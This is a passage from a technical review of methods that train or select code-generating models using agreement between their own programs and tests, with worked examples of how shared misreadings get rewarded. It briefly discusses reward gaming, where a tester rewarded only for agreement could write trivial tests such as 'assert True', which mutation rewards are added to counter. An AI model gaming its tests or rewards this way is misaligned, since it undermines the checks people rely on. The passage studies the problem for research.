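Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, also ties the tester's reward to ground truth, but bases it on how much information a test's results give about which programs are correct. On its own, this measure would reward the test that expects 7.5 as much as the one that expects 5, because both separate correct programs from wrong ones perfectly. Nunez therefore rewards a test only if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones. The method raised the share of problems solved with one program by 5.8 percentage points for a model with about 7 billion parameters and by 7.1 points for one with about 14 billion.

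CURE's largest effect was on test accuracy, which rose by 37.8 points, while the share of problems solved with one program rose by 5.3 points. Both figures are averages over five benchmarks and CURE's 7B and 14B models. A tester can evidently learn to write correct tests much more often from task descriptions alone. But these gains are not evidence about agreement between code and tests, because ground-truth tests determined the rewards.

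When Wang and colleagues used a trained tester to provide rewards, their experiment lacked most of this protection. The 4B tester wrote the tests for 150 steps of training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model's programs and tests both improved about as much as they did with ground-truth tests.

On the five benchmarks, between 66% and 87% of this tester's tests were correct, so some of the coder's rewards were probably wrong. A wrong test based on the same misreading as the coder's program would have reinforced that misreading. But the tester had learned from ground-truth tests, and because it stayed fixed while the coder trained, it could not pick up new mistakes from the coder.

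### How ZeroCoder builds a reward without labels

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, removed ground truth from both roles. One model again writes the programs and the tests, and its training uses only the results of running them on each other:

1. Before training, the model writes programs and tests once for each of 5,000 problems from APPS. ZeroCoder keeps the problems whose passing matrices are varied enough, which left between 990 and 1,396 problems, depending on the model.
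2. In each training step, the model writes eight programs and eight sets of tests per problem, and running them gives a new passing matrix.
3. A selector (MaxPass, CodeT or B4) chooses the programs that are probably correct.
4. Each chosen program earns a reward of 1, and every other program earns 0.
5. ZeroCoder draws one of the chosen programs at random. A test earns 1 if this program passes it.
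6. The test earns more for rejecting mutants, which are copies of the chosen program with a small deliberate change. This part is the share of mutants that fail the test, multiplied by a weight that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training. A test that cannot run loses 1.

The mutants are there because a tester rewarded only for agreement could write tests that every program passes, such as "assert True".

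In its first step, ZeroCoder keeps only tasks whose matrix has a rank of at least 2. The rank is the number of rows left after removing those that are combinations of other rows. If all the programs for a task pass the same tests, the rank is at most 1. The filter therefore drops tasks on which the model has already collapsed to one behaviour, whether that behaviour is right or wrong.

ZeroCoder's filter keeps tasks on which two readings compete, if some test separates them. Rewarding agreement can do the most good or harm on these tasks. The ten-program example for MBPP/294 has rank 2, so it would stay. A task can also collapse later, since ZeroCoder applies the filter only once.

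### A misreading that pays both roles

The threshold task from the CodeT experiments shows how these rewards could go to incorrect programs. If ZeroCoder used MaxPass as its selector, it would give a reward of 1 to each of the 30 programs that wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, and 0 to the 61 correct programs.

The tester's reward would then depend on one of the wrong programs, which compares numbers using ≤ instead of <. Changing ≤ to < is a typical mutation, and here it turns the wrong program into the correct one. With a threshold of 5, three possible tests would fare as follows:

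| Generated test | Chosen program (≤) | Mutant (<) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3], expected output True | passes | passes | for agreement only |
| [1, 5], expected output True | passes | fails | for agreement and for rejecting the mutant |
| [1, 5], expected output False | fails | passes | none for either |

On a misread task, the test that repeats the misreading earns the highest reward, and part of that reward is for rejecting the correct program. The mutation reward discourages weak tests, but in this case it also favours the tests that match the misreading most precisely.

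CodeT chose correctly on this matrix, but as ZeroCoder's selector it would reward the misreading in the ten-program example.

### What training without labels achieved

Fan and colleagues trained three models and compared joint training with two methods that train only the coder. In one, the model writes a fixed set of tests before training starts. In the other, it writes new tests during training but earns no reward for them. The table gives average scores over six sets of programming problems from four benchmarks:

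| Model | Before training | Coder only, fixed tests | Coder only, new tests | Joint training, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 18.8 to 20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 33.5 to 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 | 35.1 to 39.8 |

The ranges cover MaxPass, CodeT and two settings of B4. All twelve jointly trained models finished with a higher average than they started with, although their training used no known answers. This is evidence that a model can learn to program better from agreement between code and tests. In the best run of the 7B model, the score on recent LiveCodeBench problems rose from 15.1% to 20.5%.

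It is less clear how much of the difference from coder-only training came from training the tester. The coder-only methods rewarded a program only if it passed every generated test, so one wrong test could leave a correct program unrewarded. Before training, 84.4% of the 7B model's tests for LiveCodeBench were correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, a correct program would pass all eight tests in a set only about 26% of the time. Joint training used selectors that tolerate some wrong tests, which may explain part of its advantage.

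Joint training did not always make the tests more accurate. In the 7B run with the best coding score, the share of correct tests on LiveCodeBench fell from 84.4% to 75.2%, while the share of mutants they rejected rose from 6.2% to 20.1%. On MBPP, accuracy barely changed. For the 1.5B model, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 17.5% to as much as 70.6%. Training that model only as a coder raised it to about 50%, so much of the gain probably came from general skills such as writing code that runs.

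Fan and colleagues also compared outputs from before and after training. One task was to write a function that packs consecutive duplicates of a list into sublists. The original 7B model wrote a program that crashed, and its tests did not include an empty list. The trained model wrote a working program that returns an empty list for an empty input, and a test that checks for this.

Agreement can easily correct a fault like the crash, because a program that crashes passes no tests. But the description does not mention the empty list. Most programmers would probably return one too, but training would equally reinforce any other convention that the chosen programs and tests happened to share.

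### Selector drift

At several points during training, Fan and colleagues used 300 randomly drawn training problems to measure selection noise, the share of the selector's chosen programs that fail the ground-truth tests. With fixed selectors, noise fluctuated and sometimes rose as training went on. They call this selector drift and say it happens because the selectors' assumptions stop fitting the coder and tester as both change.

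A rise in noise is notable because noise should fall as the coder improves. Even a selector that picked programs at random would then choose fewer wrong ones. If noise rises instead, the selector must be contributing less.

One likely cause is the tester's reward. Whenever a selector chooses a wrong program, training rewards the tester for tests that repeat the program's mistake, and such tests become more common. Wrong programs then pass wrong tests more often, an event to which B4's usual settings assign an extremely low probability.

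But selection noise includes wrong choices caused by weak tests, wrong choices caused by shared misreadings, and problems for which all eight programs are wrong. The study therefore does not show how many wrong choices came from shared misreadings.

Another experiment suggests that weak tests were a large part of the problem. When Fan and colleagues removed the mutation reward from their best method, the 7B model's average coding score fell from 42.2 to 35.3, close to the 34.7 it scored before training. The other two models lost about two points each.

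The study also does not record which reading of each task the programs and tests followed during training. The closest measurement comes from mathematics. After one round of Zhou's training on a model's own judgements, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. None of the three had previously accepted 117 of these, so judges can come to accept the same answer even when none of them did at the start. A comparable study of programs would have to sort both programs and tests by the reading they follow at each checkpoint.

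### Recalibrating on ten labelled problems

Fan and colleagues address drift with DyB4, a version of B4 that adjusts its assumptions during training. It uses ten problems with known solutions and tests. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems. DyB4 then tries 80 combinations of B4's two settings, α and β, and keeps the one that chooses a correct program most often. This takes 2% of the training time.

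For a fair comparison, the researchers gave the fixed selectors the same ten problems as extra training data, with rewards based on ground truth. These are the average coding scores for the 7B model:

| Selector | No labelled problems | Ten labelled problems |
|---|---|---|
| MaxPass | 35.1 | 36.1 |
| CodeT | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| B4, β = 10,000 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| B4, β = 100,000 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| DyB4 | not applicable | 42.2 |

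Training with ground truth for every problem gave 43.2, so DyB4 came close with very few labels. It also beat the fixed selectors for the other two models and had lower selection noise. However, the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Adding ten correct labels lowered both B4 scores, one of them by 2.7 points, which suggests results vary considerably between runs.

DyB4 learns only two numbers from its labelled problems and applies them to every task. These numbers can reflect a general rise in how many wrong tests wrong programs pass, but they can't be used to tell which reading of a particular description its author intended. In the version of the ten-program example where the wrong tests follow the misreading, B4's formula chooses the largest-number programs under all 80 combinations, so recalibration would not change the result on such a task.

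### When low agreement is the better signal

Agreement can also supply a reward without any expected outputs. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends majority-vote training to programs. The method has models write only test inputs, runs several sampled programs on them, and scores each program by how often its output is the most common one.

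On LiveCodeBench, low agreement was a reliable sign of error. Among programs that gave the most common output on at most half of the inputs, more than 91% failed the hidden tests. High agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness. Among programs that gave the most common output on every input, 44.2% of those from Qwen3-4B and 51.9% of those from Qwen3-8B failed. These problems are hard but clearly worded, so shared faulty algorithms and test inputs that didn't expose the fault probably explain more of these failures than misreading does.

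Xu and colleagues then used agreement as a reward in two ways. The first method rewards programs in proportion to their agreement. The second, ERPO, never rewards the half of the programs with the highest agreement. It uses the rest mainly to make low-agreement behaviour less likely, and adds a penalty when sampling becomes too random.

| Model and training | Solved with one program (%) | Solved by at least one of 16 programs (%) |
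|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 26.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for agreement | 27.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for agreement | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ERPO | 35.1 | 50.9 |

Rewarding agreement directly made single programs slightly better but increased the number of problems for which none of 16 programs was correct. This would be expected if training strengthened common behaviours and removed some correct but rarer ones. For the 4B model, the small gain also disappeared on average across three benchmarks it had not trained on, while ERPO's gains carried over.

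ERPO can penalize correct programs when they are in the minority. If six of ten programs follow a misreading and four are correct, it ignores five of the six wrong programs and makes the four correct ones less likely. Its good results suggest that most low-agreement programs are faulty, so this does little harm on average.

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to tests without any training. It revises a pool of programs and a pool of tests over several rounds. It replaces a test that only a few programs pass, because the test and those programs may share a mistake. Among the tests that at least one program fails, it also picks the one that the most programs pass and prompts the model to repair the programs that fail it.

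On four benchmarks, CoSPlay raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests from 14.6% to 78.3% and the share of problems solved from 22.1% to 33.2%, again without known answers. In the ten-program example, however, the same rules would favor the wrong reading. CoSPlay would first remove the program that crashes. If the replacement followed either reading, the tests passed by the fewest programs would be those that only the largest-integer programs pass, and CoSPlay would start replacing them. The test it used for repairs would expect the largest number, so the model would rewrite its correct programs to match the wrong ones.

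### Filtering the tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, asked whether the choice of training tasks matters more than the choice of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both a proposer, which writes a Python function and an input, and a solver, which predicts what the function will print. Neither is a tester. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. The solver gets a reward either for predicting the true output or for giving the same answer as in its other attempts.

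In some runs, a filter accepted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output twice. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language in which each valid expression has exactly one result. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the invented language.

| Solver's reward | Proposer judges the solver by | Filter | Python accuracy (%) | Invented language accuracy (%) |
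|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | true output | on | 71 | 61 |
| Agreement | true output | on | 67 | 63 |
| Agreement | its own claimed output | on | 67 | 60 |
| True output | true output | off | 0.2 | 50 |
| True output | its own claimed output | off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Agreement | true output | off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Agreement | its own claimed output | off | 0.7 | 18 |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was on. Without the filter, the Python solver began giving the same wrong answer every time, and within about 200 steps its agreement was close to 100% and its accuracy close to zero.

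Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than the reward. The Python results support this, since even rewards based on true outputs failed without the filter. Many unfiltered programs had no stable output, so there was often no reliable answer to reward. In the invented language, however, results without the filter depended on the reward. Solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it.

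The researchers also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the filter. At 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test tasks hardly changed. When the share increased from 20% to 40%, test accuracy dropped from 65.1% to 0.4%. At 40%, the average over a broader mix of tasks was still slightly above its starting level, so someone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

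Coders and testers would need a different filter, because this one checks whether a program has a definite result, and a program based on a misreading of the task usually has one.

### Correcting the expected outputs

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained separate coder and tester models as opponents. The coder is rewarded for passing tests, and the tester for writing valid tests that the coder fails. They compared this with self-play, in which one model fills both roles but writes tests from the question alone, without seeing the code. Hiding the code was meant to stop the model from writing trivial tests to suit its own programs.

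| Model size | Before training | Trained on human-written tests | Self-play | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

These are average coding scores on three benchmarks. Self-play did about as well as training on human-written tests, but this doesn't show that a shared misreading is harmless. Code-A1 runs each generated input on a reference solution and replaces a wrong expected output with the correct one, and self-play appears to have used the same correction. This correction would change an expected output of 7.5 for MBPP/294 to 5, so the misreading would earn no reward.

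The tester often needed correction. After self-play, only about a third of the 7B model's tests were correct on a separate benchmark of test writing. The correction also changes the effect of showing the tester the code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing faulty code made tests worse, but here seeing the code helped. Hiding it from the separate tester lowered the 1.5B coder's average from 57.0 to 55.0. The tester could use the code to find inputs that expose bugs without passing on the code's mistakes as expected outputs.

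In another run, the tester wrote only inputs, and the reference solution supplied all the outputs. The 1.5B coder's average was almost the same, at 56.6. The coder needed good inputs from the tester, while the outputs, which a misreading would have made wrong, came from outside the model.

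## Evidence from outside the shared reading

If a program and its tests follow the same wrong reading of a task, more programs and tests from the same source will tend to confirm that reading. A remedy can either add information about what the task's author meant or make wrong programs and wrong tests fail in different ways, so that they stop agreeing.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for outside information because a model that reviews another model's code without a specification can only compare the code with itself.

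Making the errors in code and tests differ can be enough when the description determines the right answer and the mistakes are slips in arithmetic or algorithms. It is not enough for MBPP/294, because the description doesn't show whether "maximum" means the largest number or the largest integer. Writing tests from the description alone, which detected more faults in experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, keeps the tests from copying the code's mistakes but provides no further information about what the task's author meant.

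### Solving a transformed version of the problem

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* introduced semantic triangulation in November 2025 as a way to make programs' errors differ. A language model rewrites the problem as a related one that needs a different algorithm. A tool called Just-Tri-It then checks whether programs for the two problems are consistent with each other. Correct programs should always pass this check, and incorrect ones should rarely pass because a mistake in one algorithm usually has no natural counterpart in the other.

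The main transformation is inversion. If the original problem is to find the shortest distance between two points in a network, the inverse is to list every pair of points that are a given distance apart. If a program for the original problem computes a distance of 7 between A and B, a program for the inverse is consistent with it only if A and B are among the pairs it lists for distance 7.

The paper works through a contest problem in which a program receives a string and a target string. The program must replace each question mark in the first string with a letter so that the target's letters appear in order, though not necessarily side by side, or return None if this is impossible. For "ab??e" and the target "abcde", the only answer is "abcde". As described earlier, GPT-4o wrote one particular wrong program for this problem more often than a correct one. That program failed to move along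 the target properly and returned None for this example.

Just-Tri-It handles the problem in four steps:

1. The model rewrites the problem in two ways. One version asks for a list of every valid answer. The other is an inverse, which takes the first string and a filled-in answer and asks for every target that the answer would satisfy.
2. The model writes programs for the original problem and both new versions.
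3. The tool compares the listing programs with the inverse programs. If a listing program gives an answer for some target, the inverse program must include that target when it receives the answer, and the same must hold in the other direction.
4. The tool keeps a program for the original problem only if its answers appear in the lists from a listing program that passed step 3.

For "ab??e" and "abcde", a correct listing program returns only "abcde", and a correct inverse program includes the target "abcde" for that answer, so the two are consistent. The common wrong program returns None, which is not in the list, so the tool rejects it. A listing program with the same mistake would return no answers for this input and would be inconsistent with a correct inverse program. The mistake could go undetected only if an inverse program left out exactly the same targets.

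The benefit depends on whether common mistakes on the original problem correspond to common mistakes on the transformed one. Suppose 30% of programs are correct, 50% make mistake A and 20% make mistake B. Two programs for the original problem match with probability 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.38, and a matching pair is correct 24% of the time. Now suppose the transformed problem has the same shares, but the counterpart of A is the rare mistake and the counterpart of B is the common one. The probability of a match falls to 0.3² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.29, and a matching pair is correct 31% of the time. Matching errors are always most frequent when the most common mistakes correspond to each other, so any other pairing is an improvement, as long as the new problem isn't much harder.

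In experiments with GPT-4o on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, programs that passed triangulation were correct 14 to 17 percentage points more often than programs that passed the strongest alternative, a model-written condition on their outputs. Translating the problem into Chinese barely helped, which suggests that the benefit comes from needing a different algorithm rather than different wording.

The researchers also compared Just-Tri-It with a rule that returns a program only if at least half of the samples behave alike. The programs Just-Tri-It returned were correct about 7.5 percentage points more often. Triangulation took 2.5 times as long as a simple vote and used 4.9 times as many tokens.

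In about a third of its failures, the tool selected a wrong program. Half of those selections came from matching errors in the solutions to the original problem and its inverse. The model had often solved the inverse problem by calling its original solution, which repeated the mistake. In the other two thirds of failures, the tool missed a correct program, usually because the model could not solve the transformed problem.

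### Ambiguous and inexact descriptions

The paper distinguishes ambiguous descriptions from inexact ones. A description is inexact if it leaves out a detail that doesn't matter. "Return a positive element of a given list" allows either 1 or 3 for the list [1, −1, 3], and the user would accept either. A description is ambiguous if it allows a reading the author did not intend. "Find three distinct elements that sum to zero" could mean three different positions or three different values. The list [1, 1, −2] has an answer only under the first reading.

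If the description is inexact and allows several valid answers, two programs can return different outputs and both be right. A vote can then split the correct programs into small groups and select a larger group of wrong ones. Triangulation avoids this by accepting any answer on the list. On 31 contest problems with several valid answers, the programs it returned were correct 10 percentage points more often on average than those from the half-of-samples rule, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

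The theory behind triangulation assumes that no description is ambiguous. If a description is ambiguous, the model can carry a misreading into the new problem, because it creates that problem from the old description. For example, an inverse of MBPP/294 could leave one item of the list blank and require the values that would make the maximum 7.5. If the list is "a", 3, 5 and a blank, the only possible value under the largest-number reading is 7.5. This answer agrees with the program that returns the largest number, even though the benchmark's author wanted the largest integer.

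Programs that follow the largest-integer reading are also consistent with their own inverse, which has no solution for 7.5. Triangulation can therefore confirm both readings. Just-Tri-It would then select one by counting agreements, much as CodeT does, and could select the more common reading even if it is wrong.

### Tying beliefs to public examples

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) adds some information about intent from the one to three worked examples that a contest problem usually includes. It uses them as anchors, meaning evidence from outside the model that any agreement between code and tests must match. These examples concern the task being solved, unlike the ten labelled problems that DyB4 uses to adjust its settings.

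BACE assigns every program and every generated test a belief, which is the estimated probability that it is correct. Each belief starts at 20%. BACE first runs the programs on the public examples. A correct program always passes, and BACE assumes that a wrong one passes with probability 0.2. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/0.2 = 5, which raises the belief from 20% to 56%. Failing lowers it to zero.

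BACE then uses the programs to judge the generated tests. When a program with belief b passes a test, the odds that the test is correct are multiplied by

(b + 0.2(1 − b)) / (0.1b + 0.25(1 − b)).

The constants are the assumed probabilities that a wrong program passes a correct test (0.2), a correct program passes a wrong test (0.1) and a wrong program passes a wrong test (0.25). When b is 0.56, the multiplier is about 3.9, so a pass raises belief in the test, but when b is zero, the multiplier is 0.8 and a pass lowers that belief. BACE therefore lowers the belief it assigns to a group of programs and tests that agree with each other when the programs fail a public example.

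The ten programs and ten tests from the earlier MBPP/294 example show how much depends on the public example. Six programs return the largest number, three return the largest integer, as intended, and one crashes. The table gives the beliefs after one round of these updates, without the damping that BACE can apply:

| | Public example: ["a", 3, 5] gives 5 | Public example: ["a", 3, 7.5, 5] gives 5 |
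|---|---|---|
| Largest-number programs | 56% | 0% |
| Largest-integer programs | 56% | 56% |
| Tests that fit both readings | over 99% | 80% |
| Tests that fit only the largest number | 99% | 0.5% |
| Tests that fit only the largest integer | 9% | 96% |

Both readings pass the first example, so the majority decides which tests BACE gives more weight. Adding 7.5 to the list reverses the result. With the first list, BACE also overstates the evidence from the pass. It sets a wrong program's chance of passing at 20%, but a program that follows this misreading is certain to pass. The pass should multiply the odds by 1 instead of 5 because it provides no evidence about which reading is right.

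Several examples may all fit both readings. If only a tenth of the lists a person would naturally write distinguish the readings, there is a 73% chance that three randomly chosen lists all fit both. A single list chosen because its largest number is a decimal is more useful than any number of lists of whole numbers.

### Results for BACE

Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems. They compared it with AgentCoder, which treats its generated tests as correct, and CodeSIM, which writes no tests and reasons from the public examples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs:

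| Model | One program | AgentCoder | CodeSIM | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.0 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.5 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.3 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 29.6 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, trusting the generated tests completely was worse than writing one program without testing it. BACE did better than CodeSIM with all three models, but its lead with GPT-5-mini was two problems out of 80, less than the variation between runs.

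On the 37 hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 41.4% when BACE revised the programs using only the public examples. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised this to 44.1%, and revising the tests too raised it to 49.6%. Generated tests therefore seem to help even when public examples are available. All three versions used the public examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much those examples contributed. It also can't show how often the examples corrected a misreading, because contest problems are mostly clear.

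### Stronger agreement without new evidence

ConVerTest and CoSPlay improve generated tests without using any known outputs. Both start by having the model work out the expected output for the same input several times.

ConVerTest, from *Consistency Meets Verification* (February 2026), has a model write the outline of a test without its expected output. The model then completes the outline several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes programs, generates questions about possible mistakes in them, and revises the programs. ConVerTest groups and scores them as CodeT does, except that it uses the square root of the number of programs in a group. It uses a program from the highest-scoring group as a reference and discards every test that program fails.

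The table shows the percentage of tests that were correct at each stage. LBPP is a set of 161 hand-written Python problems.

| Model and benchmark | Written in one step | After voting | After discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, BigCodeBenchHard | 61 | 72 | 86 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, BigCodeBenchHard | 62 | 76 | 91 |
| Gemma 12B, BigCodeBenchHard | 35 | 51 | 90 |
| GPT-5-mini, LBPP | 70 | 77 | 84 |
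| Qwen3-Coder-480B, LBPP | 54 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemma 12B, LBPP | 38 | 53 | 84 |

These are large gains, and the last stage reduced code coverage by at most two percentage points. But the same procedure can make the tests worse on a misread task. In the ten-program example, the largest-number group scores 8 × √6 ≈ 19.6 and the largest-integer group scores 6 × √3 ≈ 10.4. ConVerTest would use a largest-number program as its reference and discard the two tests that fit only the intended reading, which would lower the share of correct tests from 60% to 50%. If the wrong tests matched no program, ConVerTest would choose the intended group, and all the remaining tests would be correct.

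The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when several wrong outputs agree. They also had people classify 100 invalid tests by cause. Of these, 28% expected behaviour that the description did not request, 15% misunderstood its logic, and 12% resulted from an ambiguous or incomplete description. The classification suggests that misreading is a common reason for wrong tests, but it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the programs shared.

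CoSPlay (Hu et al., May 2026) uses a similar vote, keeping an expected output only if at least three of four attempts agree. This vote filters out random errors well. But if the model follows a misreading in 60% of its attempts and the intended reading in 40%, the misreading gets at least three votes 48% of the time and the intended reading 18% of the time. About 73% of the tests kept by the vote then follow the misreading, compared with 60% of the attempts.

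CoSPlay also has the model sketch possible solutions and think of ways they could fail, which leads to more revealing inputs. The rounds of revision described earlier follow. The researchers measured the cost with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on samples of 200 problems:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 628 | 22.7 |
| Best of 16 programs, using 16 tests | 24,000 | 26.5 |
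| Best of 256 programs, using 256 tests | 745,000 | 22.5 |
| CoSPlay without output voting or test revision | 90,000 | 32.5 |
| Full CoSPlay | 682,000 | 37.2 |

Taking many more samples did not help, but CoSPlay improved results with a similar number of tokens. The gains were smaller for a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which rose from 65.7% to 68.2%. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports a similar decline on the extended MBPP, where CodeT's advantage over counting passed tests fell from 6.1 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.8 for one with 32 billion.

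If every program follows the same misreading, CoSPlay can remove the evidence against it. Every program will fail a correct test that distinguishes the misreading from the intended one. CoSPlay replaces any test that every program fails, because such a test cannot rank the programs. Hu and colleagues recognise that the test may expose a shared bug, so they keep it through the first step of each round, but the last step replaces it.

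When several programs tie, CoSPlay runs them on random inputs and chooses from the largest group whose outputs match. The supporting proof relies on a wrong program being unlikely to produce any particular fixed list of outputs. It doesn't rule out a large group of wrong programs that behave alike, because their outputs will match no matter how many inputs CoSPlay tries.

### Testers from other models

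A tester from another model receives the same description and no extra information about the author's intent, but its training may lead it to a different reading. In the ten-program example, the original tester writes six tests that separate the readings, and four of them follow the largest-number reading. If another model wrote four of the six for the largest-integer reading, the intended programs would pass eight tests and the others six. MaxPass would then choose correctly, but CodeT would still choose the largest-number programs, by 6 × 6 = 36 to 3 × 8 = 24, because there are twice as many of them.

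*CodeBenchGen* (2024) ran the same GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 programs on tests from each model separately. It concluded that the tests may favour the model that wrote them, and combined both sets to reduce this bias. Shared errors could cause such a bias, but so could inputs that happen to suit the model's own programs.

In a more recent engineering study, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating, for example, how a structure bends under load. They examined 249 runs in which a coding agent submitted a wrong program after its own checks. In 28.5% of these runs, the agent's tests shared an error with its code. Inadequate test coverage was more common, at 73.1%, and a run could have several problems. Because the agents had written the code themselves, the shared errors may come from copying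 the code's mistakes into the tests as well as from misreading the task.

Hamdi and colleagues then tried separate agents for coding and testing. Their best pair used GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester. Its estimated chance of succeeding in all three attempts at a task was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any single agent. The researchers call the experiment exploratory. The gain could come from separating the roles, using a second model or choosing a better tester.

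The choice of tester seems important, because the best coder was not the best tester. When the models could not run any code, the best coder succeeded in 87.1% of its coding attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Of the best tester's tests, 82.6% did both.

Counting the wrong tests that agree with the same wrong programs, as proposed earlier, would give a clearer answer if the two testers were equally accurate. Models from different companies make correlated errors, which limits how much a different tester is likely to help.

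People may differ from models more than models differ from each other. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired model-written programs with human-written ones on three problems and found that pairing improved reliability by factors of about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2. The human and model programs tended to fail on different inputs.

### Tests that a user confirms

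The person who requested the program knows what they meant, which another tester does not. A single expected output from them can rule out a reading of the task if that reading would produce a different output from the others on the same input, so they do not need to write a full set of tests.

A test can miss a fault even if its input triggers it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had fault-triggering inputs and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour. The model's error is often in the expected output, which a user can check.

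*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which asks the user about tests before it offers any programs. A model writes several programs and tests, and TiCoder runs the tests on the programs. It then shows the user one test and asks whether the expected output is right. TiCoder removes every program that fails a test the user accepts or passes a test the user rejects. The user can also answer that the behaviour is undefined for that input.

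In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for code that finds the shared elements of two lists. The user rejects a test in which the result keeps duplicates, and TiCoder removes the programs that keep them.

To choose a useful question, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, score each test t by how evenly it divides the programs:

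score(t) = min(pass, fail) / max(pass, fail),

where pass and fail are the numbers of programs that pass and fail the test, ignoring crashes. In the ten-program example, a test without decimal numbers scores 0/9 = 0, because all nine working programs pass it. A test that separates the readings scores 3/6 = 0.5. TiCoder would therefore ask about a separating test, such as whether ["a", 3, 7.5, 5] should give 7.5. If the user says no, all six largest-number programs disappear, although they were the majority.

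BACE also searches for inputs on which similar programs differ. When it finds one, it adds two tests, one with each program's output, and uses its beliefs to choose between them. A user could make that choice by saying which output is correct.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, participants had to pick the correct program from up to five suggestions or decide that none was correct. One version of the assistant only showed the suggestions. Another asked participants to accept or reject two tests first, and a third asked them to supply the expected outputs.

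| | Suggestions only | Accept or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (%) | 40 | 84 | 64 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Accepting or rejecting tests doubled the share of correct decisions, and participants found the work easier. The differences in time and the smaller improvement from supplying outputs were not statistically significant. The study was small. The researchers also selected tests that would expose at least one wrong program, so the results show how much well-chosen tests can help.

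Users also made mistakes. One task asked for the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw 0 as the expected output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder remove every correct program, so users need a way to skip questions they are unsure about.

A larger experiment used the reference solution instead of a user to answer the questions. Within five questions, the share of tasks solved with one program rose by an average of 46 percentage points across four models and two benchmarks. Real users would probably gain less, because the reference solution's answers are never wrong and the same solution defines which programs count as correct. Some tests are also too complicated for a user to check.

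Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder relies on differences between programs to choose its questions. If all the programs follow the same misreading, every test scores zero, so the ranking can't favor a test that would expose the problem. TiCoder might still happen to show the user a test that expects 7.5. If the user rejected it, every program would be removed, and the user would then know that the model had misunderstood the request.
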